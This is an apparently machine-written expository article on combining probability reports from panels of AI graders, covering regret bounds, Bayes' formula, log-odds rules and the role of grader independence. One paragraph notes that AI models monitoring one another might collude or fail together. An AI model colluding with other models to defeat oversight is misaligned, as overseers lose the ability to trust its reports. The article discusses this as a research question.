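# Combining the judgements of several AI graders: regret bounds for Bayesian experts, and what happens when the graders are not independent

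## The problem of combining AI graders, and how a combining rule is scored

Forecast aggregation is the problem of combining several probabilities for the same event into one. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) starts with an example in which three weather services gave a 60%, 77% and 90% chance of rain in Tel Aviv on the same Friday. The same problem now comes up in evaluating AI systems. A *grader* is an AI model that reads an item, such as a chatbot's response, and reports a probability that the item has some property, such as breaking a rule. A *panel* is a set of graders that judge the same item, and a *combining rule* is a function that turns their reports into a single number.

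In practice, the combining rule is often a vote. Inspect, a software framework for evaluations published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), accepts a list of grader models in place of a single one. According to Inspect's documentation page *Model Grading*, each model grades the item separately, and a grade stands only if more than half of the models return it. A vote discards how sure each grader was. Graders could report probabilities instead, but the best way to combine those depends on facts that the graders' reports do not contain.

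### A panel of two

Suppose that two graders, A and B, check 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 100 (10%) break a rule. Each grader reports the probability that a response breaks the rule, and this is always either 0 or 0.5. Grader A reports 0.5 for all 100 responses that break the rule and for 100 of the 900 harmless ones, and reports 0 for the other 800. These probabilities are accurate, because half of the 200 responses marked 0.5 break the rule and none of the 800 marked 0 do. Grader B's counts are the same.

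Now both graders report 0.5 for one response. Each grader flags one harmless response in nine, so if their false alarms are unrelated, both flag one in 81, or about 11 of the 900. Both also flag all 100 violations, so 100 of the roughly 111 responses with two reports of 0.5 break the rule, and the right combined probability is about 0.9. If A and B instead react to exactly the same feature of the text, B flags the same 200 responses as A, B's report adds no information, and the right combined probability is 0.5. A simple average returns 0.5 in both cases.

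The operator of the panel sees the two reports, but not the evidence behind them or how much A's evidence overlaps with B's. The operator often does not know the 10% figure either, and it matters just as much. If half of all responses broke the rule, a well-informed report of 0.5 would mean the grader had learned nothing, and two such reports from unrelated graders would leave the probability at 0.5.

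### State, signals and regret

Arieli and colleagues formalize this situation. The *state* $\omega$ is the true answer for the item, 0 or 1. The *base rate*, or prior, $\mu$ is the probability that the state is 1 before anyone looks at the item. Grader $i$ receives a *signal* $s_i$, which is all its evidence about the item. The *information structure* $P$ is the joint probability distribution of the state and all the signals, so it includes the base rate, the quality of each grader's evidence and any overlap between graders' evidence. A *Bayesian expert* knows the base rate and how signals arise, and reports the exact probability of state 1 given its own signal, $x_i = P(\omega = 1 \mid s_i)$. The combining rule $f$ takes only $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as input.

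The score is the squared loss, $(f-\omega)^2$. An output of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the response does break the rule and 0.81 if it does not. On average this loss is lowest for someone who states the true probability, which makes it a *proper scoring rule*. Raw loss is still a poor measure of a combining rule, because hard items raise it for everybody. Arieli and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of an *omniscient benchmark*, the forecast $\hat{x} = P(\omega = 1 \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)$ of someone who knows the information structure and sees every signal. The expected extra loss of the rule is

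$$L(f,P) = E\big[(f-\omega)^2 - (\hat{x}-\omega)^2\big].$$

This expression has a simpler form. Fix the signals. Given them, the state is 1 with probability $\hat{x}$, so the expected loss of an output $f$ is

$$\hat{x}(1-f)^2 + (1-\hat{x})f^2 = f^2 - 2\hat{x}f + \hat{x}.$$

For the benchmark's own output, $f = \hat{x}$, this comes to $\hat{x} - \hat{x}^2$. Subtracting it leaves $f^2 - 2\hat{x}f + \hat{x}^2$, which is $(f-\hat{x})^2$. Averaging over the signals then gives

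$$L(f,P) = E\big[(f-\hat{x})^2\big].$$

The state has dropped out, leaving a loss exactly equal to the mean squared distance between the combining rule's output and the benchmark. The derivation needs only that $\hat{x}$ is the true probability given the signals and that the signals determine the output. It does not require independent graders or Bayesian reports.

For A and B with unrelated false alarms, the simple average fares as follows:

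| Reports | Share of items | Benchmark | Average | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0, in either order | 17.8% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0 and 0 | 71.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each distance by its share gives an expected extra loss of 0.0289. About two fifths of that comes from the middle row, where one grader has ruled out a violation but the average is still 0.25. When A and B have identical evidence, the average matches the benchmark on every item, so its extra loss is zero.

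So the extra loss depends on the information structure, which the operator does not know. *Regret* deals with this by taking the worst case. For a class $C$ of information structures, such as all those with two unrelated graders,

$$R_C(f) = \sup_{P \in C} L(f,P).$$

If a rule has a regret of 0.03 over a class of structures, its expected extra loss is at most 0.03 under any structure in the class, but this guarantee doesn't extend to structures outside it. A rule that ignores the panel and always returns 0.5 has a squared loss of exactly 0.25 on every item, so a guarantee of 0.25 is useless. The lowest achievable regret for two Bayesian graders with unrelated evidence is about a tenth of 0.25 (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*).

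### Independent evidence and nested evidence

"Unrelated" has an exact meaning here. Graders are *conditionally independent* if, once the state is fixed, one grader's signal carries no information about another's:

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid \omega) = P(s_1 \mid \omega)\,P(s_2 \mid \omega).$$

Graders' reports can be conditionally independent and still be correlated across all items. A and B each report 0.5 on 20% of responses, so if their reports were unrelated, both would report 0.5 on 4% of responses. They do so on 11.1%, because both respond to real violations. Conditional independence rules out any further link between their reports among the harmless responses or among the violations. For example, suppose one grader checks arithmetic answers by redoing the sum and another looks them up in a table. They come close to meeting the condition if the first grader's calculation errors are unrelated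 to gaps in the table. When every grader's signal also follows the same distribution, as with A and B, the graders are *conditionally i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed).

The other special case is nested evidence. Two graders are *Blackwell-ordered* if one sees everything the other sees, and possibly more. Such a pair is easy to build in Inspect, where a grader reads the original question and the submission by default, and an option adds the full conversation. A grader with the conversation and a grader without it are Blackwell-ordered, provided that the first takes in everything the second does. The omniscient benchmark is then the better-informed grader's report. The operator's only difficulty is that they cannot tell from the two numbers which grader is better informed.

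The name goes back to a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates. One source of information dominates another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it, and this holds exactly when adding noise to the stronger source's signals could reproduce the weaker one. This comparison judges each source on its own, and it is easy to confuse with the condition on pairs. A and B have identical records, so by Blackwell's test each dominates the other. But when their false alarms are unrelated, neither sees the other's evidence, and together they support 0.9 where each alone supports 0.5. Nested evidence would be a reason to drop a grader from the panel, but it is not enough that another grader is at least as good for every decision.

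### How demanding the benchmark is

The omniscient benchmark has two things that the operator lacks, the information structure and the raw signals. Lacking the raw signals can be enough to make the benchmark unattainable. Suppose the rule is that a chatbot must reply in the language of the question, and that half of all questions and half of all replies are in French, independently of each other. One grader sees only the question and the other sees only the reply. Neither can tell whether the reply follows the rule, so both report 0.5 on every item. Anyone who saw both the question and the reply would know the answer, but no combining rule can recover it from reports that are the same for every item. Arieli and colleagues use a structure of this form.

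Comparing the operator with an easier opponent, who knows the information structure but sees only the graders' reports, does not help the operator. When graders are conditionally independent or Blackwell-ordered, the comparison is unchanged, because someone who knows the structure can get everything relevant in the signals from the reports. Arieli and colleagues show that the easier opponent does not help for unrestricted structures either. A slight change to each grader's evidence lets this opponent work out the state from the reports, and the operator is as badly off as before.

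Another benchmark is the best single grader. Copying A has zero regret by that standard, since B is no better. But A's expected loss is 0.05, which is 0.04 higher than the 0.01 of the omniscient forecast, which uses all the evidence. Even the simple average does slightly better than either grader alone.

The best-single-expert comparison comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, where "regret" has a different meaning. In that setting, an algorithm receives advice over many rounds and learns the outcome or its own payoff after each one. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best expert in hindsight. Good algorithms push the average regret per round towards zero, typically by shifting weight to experts with a good record. One-shot regret concerns a single round, so there is no record to use and the regret does not shrink with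 time. Its worst case is taken over information structures instead of sequences of outcomes, and its benchmark is the panel's pooled knowledge. An algorithm whose average regret against the best single expert approaches zero may still be far from this omniscient benchmark.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example of the gap between following the best single expert and knowing the full structure. Two forecasters are *calibrated*, meaning that it rains on a share $p$ of the days to which they give probability $p$. One forecaster reports a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the last third. The other reports 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. Both can be calibrated only if the middle third is completely dry and it rains on two days in three during the rest of the period. Someone who should prepare for rain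 whenever its probability exceeds 1/2 can make the right choice in every third by reading both forecasts. Someone who follows only one forecaster can't, because each forecaster gives the same probability for the dry middle third and one of the wet thirds. Guo, Li and Mu propose an intermediate benchmark, the best payoff that calibration alone guarantees. It is at least as demanding as the best single expert when calibration is exact, and generally less demanding than full knowledge of the structure.

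For a panel of AI graders, the omniscient benchmark is useful because it measures how much of the panel's evidence the combining rule wastes, which is what the operator wants to know. Its drawback is that regret may be high because the reports contain too little information, not because the rule is bad.

### What the theory assumes about a grader

The elements of the theory correspond to parts of a grading pipeline, some more comfortably than others.

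| In the theory | In a panel of AI graders |
|---|---|
| State | Whether the response really breaks the rule |
| Base rate | The share of such responses that break it |
| Signal | What one model picks up from the text |
| Report | The probability that the model states |
| Information structure | The joint pattern of what all the models pick up, and miss, over items of this kind |
| Omniscient benchmark | A judge who knows that pattern and has everything the models picked up |

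The signal is hard to map onto AI graders because in the theory the experts see different evidence, whereas Inspect sends every panel member the same question, submission and criterion. Two Bayesian experts with the same base rate and the same text would report the same number. When AI graders disagree, the cause must be differences in what the models pick up from the text and how they reason about it, so the signal has to represent those differences. The state can also be hard to map. If the question is whether a human reviewer will uphold a flag, the text may only partly determine the answer. Chen and colleagues study that case by treating the evidence as information about a hidden probability of the outcome, not about the outcome itself.

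The theory also assumes that every expert uses the same, correct base rate. Inspect's standard grading template has fields for the question, the submission, the criterion and the instructions, but none for a base rate. Each model therefore has to use its own estimate of how common violations are, and these estimates may differ.

Bayesian reporting is a strong requirement. A Bayesian expert reports the same number each time it reads the same item, but AISI warns that under default settings a grader's verdict on a borderline answer can change from run to run. Calibration is a weaker requirement, and an operator with labelled items can check it. A grader can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, as it would be if it reported 0.1 for every response in the example. Even so, a calibrated grader counts as a Bayesian expert whose only signal is its own report. The bounds for independent Bayesian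 experts therefore also apply to independent calibrated graders, but the benchmark is then based only on their reports and leaves out any evidence they failed to use.

The one-shot setting, with a single item and no feedback, fits a new rule or a newly released model, but it is too pessimistic for a panel that has graded thousands of similar items. Even without any labels, an operator can estimate the base rate by averaging a Bayesian grader's past reports. Grader A, for example, reports 0.5 on a fifth of responses and 0 on the rest, which gives an estimate of 0.1.

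The remaining assumption, independence, has the most evidence against it. Inspect's documentation describes models as grading "independently", but this means only that they grade separately. Separate graders can still have *shared evidence*, which several of them see and take into account, or a *shared error*, a common cause of mistakes that none of them can see or correct for. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, point out that most classical ways of combining votes, including majority voting, assume conditional independence, and that common training data, architectures and prompts undermine it. *CARE* (2026) gives verbosity as an example of a hidden factor that sways all the judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured dependence strong enough to reduce nine judges to about two effective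 votes.

There is also no agreement on what independence between AI models should mean. AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI alignment and control, lists this among its open problems. Some safety proposals have AI models monitor one another and rely on those models being independent, and AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invites work on the precise definition of independence that these proposals need. The agenda cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which warns that agents with the same training might collude or fail together. A condition on the agents' signals does not settle whether they collude, because collusion depends on strategy. For the narrower task of combining reports, conditional independence is at least a precise candidate definition, and with only two graders it is enough to make a useful guarantee possible.

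## Combining two independent graders: rules and regret bounds

Arieli and colleagues found rules for combining two graders' reports that stay close to the omniscient benchmark whenever the graders are Blackwell-ordered or conditionally independent. The Blackwell-ordered case is simpler because the benchmark is the better-informed grader's report. Without any such restriction, no rule can guarantee regret below 1/4, the regret guaranteed by always reporting 0.5.

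### When one grader knows more

Suppose half of all responses break the rule. One grader has no information and always reports 0.5, while the other is always right and reports 0 or 1. The average of their reports is 0.25 or 0.75, always 0.25 away from the right answer, so the extra loss is 0.25², or 0.0625.

Averaging never does worse than this on a nested pair. Let $x_1$ be the less-informed report and $x_2$ the better-informed one. The average differs from $x_2$ by half of $x_2-x_1$, so the extra loss is a quarter of $E[(x_2-x_1)^2]$. Since $x_1$ is the mean of $x_2$ given the less-informed grader's information, that expectation equals $E[x_2^2]-E[x_1^2]$. The first term is at most $\mu$ and the second is at least $\mu^2$, so the difference is at most $\mu-\mu^2$, which is never more than 1/4. The extra loss is therefore at most 1/16.

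In that example the operator should have followed the grader who reported 0 or 1, because a Bayesian expert who reports 0 or 1 is always right. But Arieli and colleagues show that always following the report further from 0.5 can be worse than averaging. Suppose again that half of all responses break the rule. The less-informed grader reports 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. After a 0.2, the better-informed grader reports 0 five times in seven and 0.7 twice in seven. After a 0.8, it reports 1 or 0.3 with the same frequencies. On two sevenths of items, the operator sees 0.2 with 0.7, or 0.8 with 0.3. The less-informed report is the more extreme one in both pairs, so the operator follows it and is off by 0.5. The extra loss is 2/7 × 0.25, or about 0.0714. Replacing 0.7 with 0.79 and 0.3 with 0.21 raises the loss to about 0.088.

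A good rule should therefore give more weight to extreme reports, but not all of it. The *precision rule* of Arieli and colleagues uses the quantity

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{x(1-x)},$$

which is 4 for a report of 0.5, 6.25 for 0.2 and about 101 for 0.01. Statisticians call the reciprocal of a variance the precision, and $x(1-x)$ is the variance of an event with probability $x$. The output is a weighted average,

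$$f_{pre}(x_1,x_2) = \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2}{w_1+w_2},$$

where $w_i = \phi(x_i)$ if the reports differ by at most 0.4, and $w_i = \sqrt{\phi(x_i)}$ if they differ by more. A report of exactly 0 or 1 overrides the other report. For 0.2 and 0.7, the rule returns 0.43.

The change of weights at 0.4 looks arbitrary, and it came partly from trial and error. Arieli and colleagues derived the square-root weights by imagining an adversary who picks the information structure. These weights turned out to be vulnerable when the two reports were close together, and simulations suggested the replacement. With it, the regret over all Blackwell-ordered pairs is

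$$\frac{5\sqrt5-11}{8} \approx 0.0225.$$

No rule can do better, as Arieli and colleagues show with an example in which a coin toss decides which grader is better informed. The base rate is 1/2, and the less-informed grader reports $x$ or $1-x$, for some $x$ below 1/2. After a report of $x$, the better-informed grader reports 0 or $1-x$, and after a report of $1-x$ it reports 1 or $x$. The operator therefore sometimes sees one report of $x$ and one of $1-x$, and cannot tell which came from the better-informed grader. The best output is then 0.5, which differs from the better-informed grader's report by $1/2-x$. Such pairs occur on a fraction $x/(1-x)$ of items, and when $x$ is about 0.19 the resulting loss reaches 0.0225.

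### Bayes' formula for two independent reports

When the graders are conditionally independent, the right answer can lie outside the range of their reports, so no weighted average of the reports can equal it. The 0.9 for graders A and B is an example.

The correct formula is easiest to derive with odds. The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds in one grader's report are the base-rate odds multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often the grader's signal arises when the state is 1 than when it is 0:

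$$\frac{x_i}{1-x_i} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{P(s_i\mid\omega=1)}{P(s_i\mid\omega=0)}.$$

Grader A flags every violation and one in nine harmless responses, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 9. The base-rate odds of a violation are 1/9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1, which match A's reported probability of 0.5.

Under conditional independence, the combined odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by both likelihood ratios. The operator does not see the ratios, but can recover each one by dividing the odds of the report by the base-rate odds. Substituting gives

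$$\frac{\hat{x}}{1-\hat{x}} = \frac{x_1}{1-x_1}\cdot\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}.$$

Each report already includes the base rate, so multiplying the two counts it twice, and the last factor removes one copy. For A and B this gives 1 × 1 × 9, or odds of 9, which is a probability of 0.9. Dividing odds of $r$ by $1+r$ turns them back into a probability. If $r$ stands for the right-hand side of the equation above, the formula becomes

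$$\hat{x} = g(\mu,x_1,x_2) = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

The operator needs only the two reports and the base rate. The rest of the information structure has dropped out.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, point out that, surprisingly, this formula gives a lower answer when the base rate is higher and the reports stay the same. If the base rate is 30%, two reports of 0.5 combine to 0.7, because both graders have found evidence for the event. If the base rate is 70%, the same two reports are evidence against the event and combine to 0.3. The effect can be very large when the event is rare. Slides on the same work, also titled *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of a volcanic eruption at 10% and 1%. If eruptions have a base rate of 5%, the formula gives about 2%. If the base rate is 0.000001%,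 both forecasters must have seen very strong signs of an eruption, and the formula gives more than 99.99%.

### Guessing the base rate from the reports

An operator who does not know the base rate can put a guess into Bayes' formula. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two reports as the guess, which gives the *average-prior rule*:

$$f_{avg}(x_1,x_2) = g\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\,x_1,\,x_2\right).$$

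The guess is crude but has some logic. A Bayesian grader's reports average out to the base rate, so a single report is a noisy, unbiased estimate of it. The operator has only these two estimates.

The resulting regret is 0.0260, less than half the regret of averaging, which is still 0.0625 because a grader who has learned nothing is conditionally independent of every other grader. The average-prior rule does worst when the base rate is 12%, one grader has learned nothing and always reports 0.12, and the other reports either 0 or 0.746. When the second grader reports 0.746, the right output is 0.746, but the rule also counts the 0.12 as evidence and returns about 0.34. This happens on 16% of items. On the rest, the second grader reports 0 and the rule correctly returns 0.

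A grader could have any number of possible signals, so Arieli and colleagues first had to simplify the search for this worst case. If the base rate and one grader's distribution of reports are fixed, the expected loss is linear in the other grader's distribution. A linear function reaches its maximum at an extreme point, and here the extreme points are distributions in which the grader gives at most two different reports. The worst case therefore has at most five unknowns: the base rate and two possible reports for each grader. A computer search over these five numbers produced the 0.0260.

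A similar argument shows that bounds for independent graders also hold for nested ones. For any fixed rule, the extra loss on a nested pair is an average over the less-informed grader's reports, so it is largest when that grader always gives the same report. A constant report carries no information, so that grader is conditionally independent of the other. The rule's extra loss on any nested pair is therefore no greater than its extra loss on some independent pair. An operator who can't tell whether two graders are nested or independent can use a rule designed for independent graders and keep its guarantee.

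Arieli and colleagues also give a slightly better version of the average-prior rule, which they call non-intuitive. It sets the guessed base rate to $0.49(x_1+x_2)$ when the reports add up to at most 1, and to $0.49(x_1+x_2)+0.02$ otherwise. This moves the guess slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and lowers the regret to 0.0250.

For graders A and B, the average-prior rule works well when they disagree but badly when they agree. When one reports 0.5 and the other 0, it correctly returns 0, whereas averaging returns 0.25. When two graders give the same report, the rule uses that number as the base rate, so neither report counts as evidence and the rule returns the number unchanged. It therefore returns 0.5 on the 11.1% of items where A and B both report 0.5, although the benchmark there is 0.9. Its expected extra loss is 0.111 × 0.4², or about 0.018, compared with 0.029 for averaging.

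### Why no rule can get below 0.0225

An aggregation rule that returned 0.9 for two reports of 0.5 would be perfect for A and B, but it would fail badly if most responses broke the rule being checked. Arieli and colleagues use this conflict to derive a lower bound on the regret of every aggregation rule.

Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1/2 and consider two information structures. In the first, the base rate is $x$, and each grader reports either 0 or 0.5. A grader's reports must average out to the base rate, so each grader reports 0.5 on a share $2x$ of items. A report of 0 rules out state 1, which means that both graders report 0.5 whenever the state is 1. These items are a share $x$ of the total, half of the items on which a given grader reports 0.5. The other half have state 0, so a grader reports 0.5 on a share $x/(1-x)$ of the items with state 0. By conditional independence, both do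 so on the square of that share. Over all items, the two graders both report 0.5 with probability

$$x + (1-x)\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^2 = \frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Both graders report 0.5 with probability $x/(1-x)$. State 1 accounts for $x$ of this probability, so the benchmark after two reports of 0.5 is $x$ divided by $x/(1-x)$, which is $1-x$. With $x = 0.1$, this structure is the pair A and B. Both report 0.5 on 11.1% of items, and the benchmark for those items is 0.9.

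The second structure mirrors the first, with a base rate of $1-x$ and each grader reporting either 1 or 0.5. The two graders again both report 0.5 with probability $x/(1-x)$, but the benchmark is now $x$.

Now let a coin toss choose between the two structures. Suppose that a rule returns $f$ for two reports of 0.5. Its expected extra loss from these items, averaged over the coin toss, is

$$\frac{x}{1-x}\cdot\frac{(f-(1-x))^2+(f-x)^2}{2} = \frac{x}{1-x}\left[\left(f-\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12-x\right)^2\right].$$

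The best choice is $f = 1/2$, and it still leaves a loss of

$$h(x) = \frac{x}{1-x}\left(\frac12-x\right)^2.$$

The average of two losses cannot exceed the larger one. So for any rule, at least one of the two structures produces an extra loss of $h(x)$ or more. This is true for every $x$, and the bound is strongest where $h$ is largest. Setting the derivative of $\log h$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{1-x} = \frac{2}{\frac12-x}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 4x^2-6x+1=0.$$

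The root below 1/2 is $x = (3-\sqrt5)/4$, about 0.191. At this root, $x/(1-x)$ equals $\sqrt5-2$ and $(1/2-x)^2$ equals $(3-\sqrt5)/8$. Their product is $(5\sqrt5-11)/8$, or about 0.0225, which is the same floor as for nested graders.

In both structures, the two graders have the same distribution of signals. The floor therefore also applies to conditionally i.i.d. graders, and knowing that two graders are equally good doesn't help an operator in the worst case. This is because both graders can report 0.5 whether violations are rare or common, and no function of the reports can distinguish these cases.

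Arieli and colleagues conjectured that for i.i.d. graders the lowest achievable regret equals this lower bound, and that the average-prior rule achieves it. Numerical simulations supported the conjecture, and it holds if each grader has only two possible reports. The general proof fails because the reduction to two reports no longer works. Both graders must have the same distribution, so changing one grader's distribution changes the other's. This makes the loss quadratic instead of linear, and its maximum need not be at an extreme point.

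### Later rules that almost reach the floor

For pairs that need not be identical, the results of 2018 left a gap between the floor of 0.0225 and the 0.0250 of the tuned rule. Guo and colleagues closed most of it by having a computer construct the rule. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which "nature" picks an information structure and the operator picks a combining rule. Nature's payoff is the rule's extra loss. Their algorithm plays the game over many rounds:

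1. Nature starts with equal weights on a long list of information structures.
2. The operator's side computes the best rule against those weights. This is easy, because the best output for a pair of reports is the probability of state 1 given the reports and the weights.
3. Nature shifts weight towards the structures on which that rule did badly.
4. After many rounds, the algorithm averages all the rules from step 2, and the average is nearly optimal against every structure on the list.

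Guo and colleagues prove that a finite list can represent the infinite set of structures if the grid of base rates and reports is fine enough and the combining rule's output cannot jump when a report changes slightly. This guarantees that a nearly optimal rule can be found in polynomial time, but the bound on the running time grows with the 79th power of the desired precision. In practice they used a coarser grid and obtained a rule with an estimated regret of 0.0226. The rule is a table of numbers with interpolation between them, so there is no formula to inspect.

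Chen and colleagues supplied a formula in April 2026. Their rule adds up the log-odds of the two reports and multiplies the sum by a constant $\alpha$:

$$\log\frac{f_\alpha}{1-f_\alpha} = \alpha\left(\log\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}+\log\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}\right),$$

so the odds of the output are the product of the two reports' odds, raised to the power $\alpha$.

Bayes' formula also adds the two log-odds, but then subtracts the log-odds of the base rate. Setting $\alpha = 1$ skips the subtraction and counts the base rate twice, while setting $\alpha = 1/2$ averages the log-odds. The best value for conditionally independent graders is 0.5168, slightly above 1/2. It gives a regret of 0.022599, which is within 0.00006 of the floor.

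The small excess over 1/2 means the rule extremizes slightly when the two graders agree. If both report 0.1, it returns 0.094. Guo and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their computed rule, which gives more extreme outputs than the earlier rules when both reports are near 0 or near 1.

| Rule | Output for reports of 0.1 and 0.1 | Regret for independent graders |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
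| Average-prior | 0.1 | 0.0260 |
| Average-prior, tuned | 0.102 | 0.0250 |
| Computed by playing the game | below 0.1 | 0.0226 |
| Log-odds with $\alpha = 0.5168$ | 0.094 | 0.022599 |
| Floor for any rule | – | 0.022542 |

In this table, the only large improvement for an operator comes from replacing averaging with any of the other rules. The log-odds rule has the lowest regret and is among the simplest to implement. But it does not help with A and B. Two reports of 0.5 both have log-odds of zero, so the rule returns 0.5 for any value of $\alpha$, and the extra loss is still about 0.018.

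*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) still lists an upper bound specific to i.i.d. pairs as an open problem. The new log-odds rule's bound holds for all conditionally independent pairs, including i.i.d. ones, so the lowest achievable regret for i.i.d. graders must lie between 0.022542 and 0.022599. This nearly settles the first half of the conjecture about i.i.d. graders, but leaves open whether the average-prior rule achieves the lower bound.

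All the upper bounds for independent graders rest partly on numerical search, as does the upper bound for the precision rule, which required four maximizations over three variables each. Arieli and colleagues ran their searches in Matlab. Chen and colleagues searched the whole space for candidate worst cases, then checked each candidate on a grid with steps of 0.00001. Any structure that a search finds does produce the stated loss, so apart from rounding, the true regret can't be lower than the published figure, though it could be higher. A large error is unlikely because the functions are smooth and have only five variables, but the fourth and fifth digits are less reliable than the lower bounds, which have full proofs.

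Before this line of work, the usual advice was to average probabilities when the information is redundant and log-odds when the sources are independent. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) summarize this advice in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, and add that it came from narrow statistical models, which may not fit and which an operator often cannot check. The worst-case bounds weaken the case for averaging probabilities even for nested evidence, where one report is fully redundant. Averaging probabilities has a worst-case regret of 0.0625 there, while the log-odds rule's stays at 0.0226.

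### Items whose outcome stays uncertain

We have assumed so far that complete evidence would always reveal the state. This holds for arithmetic answers but not for a human reviewer's decision on a flag, because two reviewers may disagree about the same text, and even a perfect reading of it gives only the probability of a decision. Chen and colleagues model such items with a hidden probability that takes one of two values, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and the operator knows neither value. The earlier model is the special case in which the two values are 0 and 1.

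The change can alter the right answer for A and B. Suppose that 20% of responses are borderline, and that reviewers uphold half of the flags on these and none of the flags on other responses. Two graders who both recognize borderline responses perfectly will each report 0.5 on that 20% and 0 on the rest, as A and B do. The base rate is again 10%. But when both report 0.5, the right answer is now 0.5, because both have learned the same thing and the text has nothing more to reveal. Bayes' formula with the correct base rate would return 0.9. The two graders are independent given the hidden probability, but not given the reviewer's decision.

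Regret is necessarily somewhat higher in this setting. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of 31/1326, or about 0.0234, using two structures in which the graders report either 1/6 or 5/6. In the first, the hidden probability is 0 or 5/6, and only a report of 5/6 is conclusive. In the second, the hidden probability is 1/6 or 1, and only a report of 1/6 is conclusive. When the graders disagree, the right answer is 5/6 in the first structure and 1/6 in the second. The operator doesn't know which structure applies, so can't do better than answering 1/2. These disagreements account for about nine tenths of the unavoidable regret.

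The log-odds rule with $\alpha = 0.585$ has a regret of 0.0255. The older rules' regrets rise more, to 0.0311 for the average-prior rule and 0.0303 for its tuned version. Nothing changes for nested graders, because the benchmark is still the better-informed report, and the precision rule's regret stays at 0.0225.

Past reports are also less useful when outcomes are uncertain. If the states are 0 and 1, the base rate can be worked out from past reports, and Bayes' formula then matches the benchmark exactly. If the states are hidden probabilities, Chen and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225, even if it uses full knowledge of how often each grader gives each report. A version of their rule that uses only the base rate comes close, with a regret of 0.0228.

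### Asking each grader about the other

The lower bounds assume that each grader reports only one number. Kong studies what happens if each grader also states what it expects the other to report.

For nested graders, the extra answer reduces the regret to zero. Suppose one grader reports 0.7 and expects the other to report 0.3, while the second reports 0.3 and expects the first to report 0.3 as well. The first grader correctly predicted a report different from its own, so it must be the one that sees the other's evidence, and the operator can follow its 0.7.

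For independent graders, the second question distinguishes the two structures behind the lower bound, even though the first reports are the same in both. In one structure, when A reports 0.5, it thinks there is a 50% chance of a violation. If there is a violation, B will report 0.5. If the response is harmless, B will report 0.5 only one time in nine and otherwise 0. A therefore expects B's report to be about 0.28. In the mirror structure, where 90% of responses break the rule, a grader who reports 0.5 expects about 0.72 from the other.

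One of Kong's rules uses the average of these expectations as the guess for the base rate. For A and B, the guess is 0.28 instead of 0.5, and Bayes' formula gives 0.72. The expected extra loss falls from 0.018 to about 0.0035. Over all conditionally independent pairs, this rule has an estimated regret of 0.0072, and a more elaborate version has 0.00255. No rule can have a regret below 0.00144 in this setting.

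These gains are much larger than the difference between the average-prior and log-odds rules, and asking an AI model a second question takes little compute. But the guarantee requires each grader to know how the other reaches its reports. That is a stronger assumption than being right about the item, and an AI model that reads a single response has no obvious way to meet it.

### What a regret of 0.0225 means in practice

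A regret of 0.0225 limits the mean squared distance from the benchmark, so the combined probability has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15. The errors can be concentrated on some of the items. In the worst structure with rare violations, the base rate is 19% and both graders report 0.5 on 24% of items. The log-odds and average-prior rules output 0.5 on those items, when they should output 0.81, and are exactly right on all the others.

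The total losses in that structure help to put the figure in proportion:

| Forecast | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|
| Omniscient benchmark | 0.036 |
| Average-prior or log-odds rule | 0.059 |
| Copying one grader | 0.095 |
| Always returning the base rate | 0.155 |

So even here the combined forecast is much better than a single grader's, although it loses about 60% more than the benchmark.

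A small regret in probabilities can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the operator of A and B sends every response with a combined probability above 0.6 to a human reviewer. With the omniscient forecast, the reviewer would see 111 of the 1,000 responses, including all 100 violations. The log-odds and average-prior rules return 0.5 for those 111 responses and 0 for the other 889, so the reviewer would see none of the violations. Yet the rules' extra loss is only 0.018, well within the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would fix this panel, but in the mirror structure the reviewer would then get responses for which the right probability is only 0.1. To choose a threshold, the operator has to know roughly how common violations are.

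## Combining three or more independent graders: why the base rate must be known

The more graders a panel has, the more the right combined probability depends on the base rate. Suppose a third grader, C, has the same record as A and B, and its false alarms are unrelated to theirs. Each grader flags all 100 violations and one in nine of the 900 harmless responses, so all three together flag only about one harmless response. When all three report 0.5, about 100 out of 101 such responses break the rule, so the right combined probability is 0.988. In the mirror case, where 90% of responses break the rule, three reports of 0.5 should combine to 0.012. An operator who does not know which case applies can only hedge by answering 0.5.

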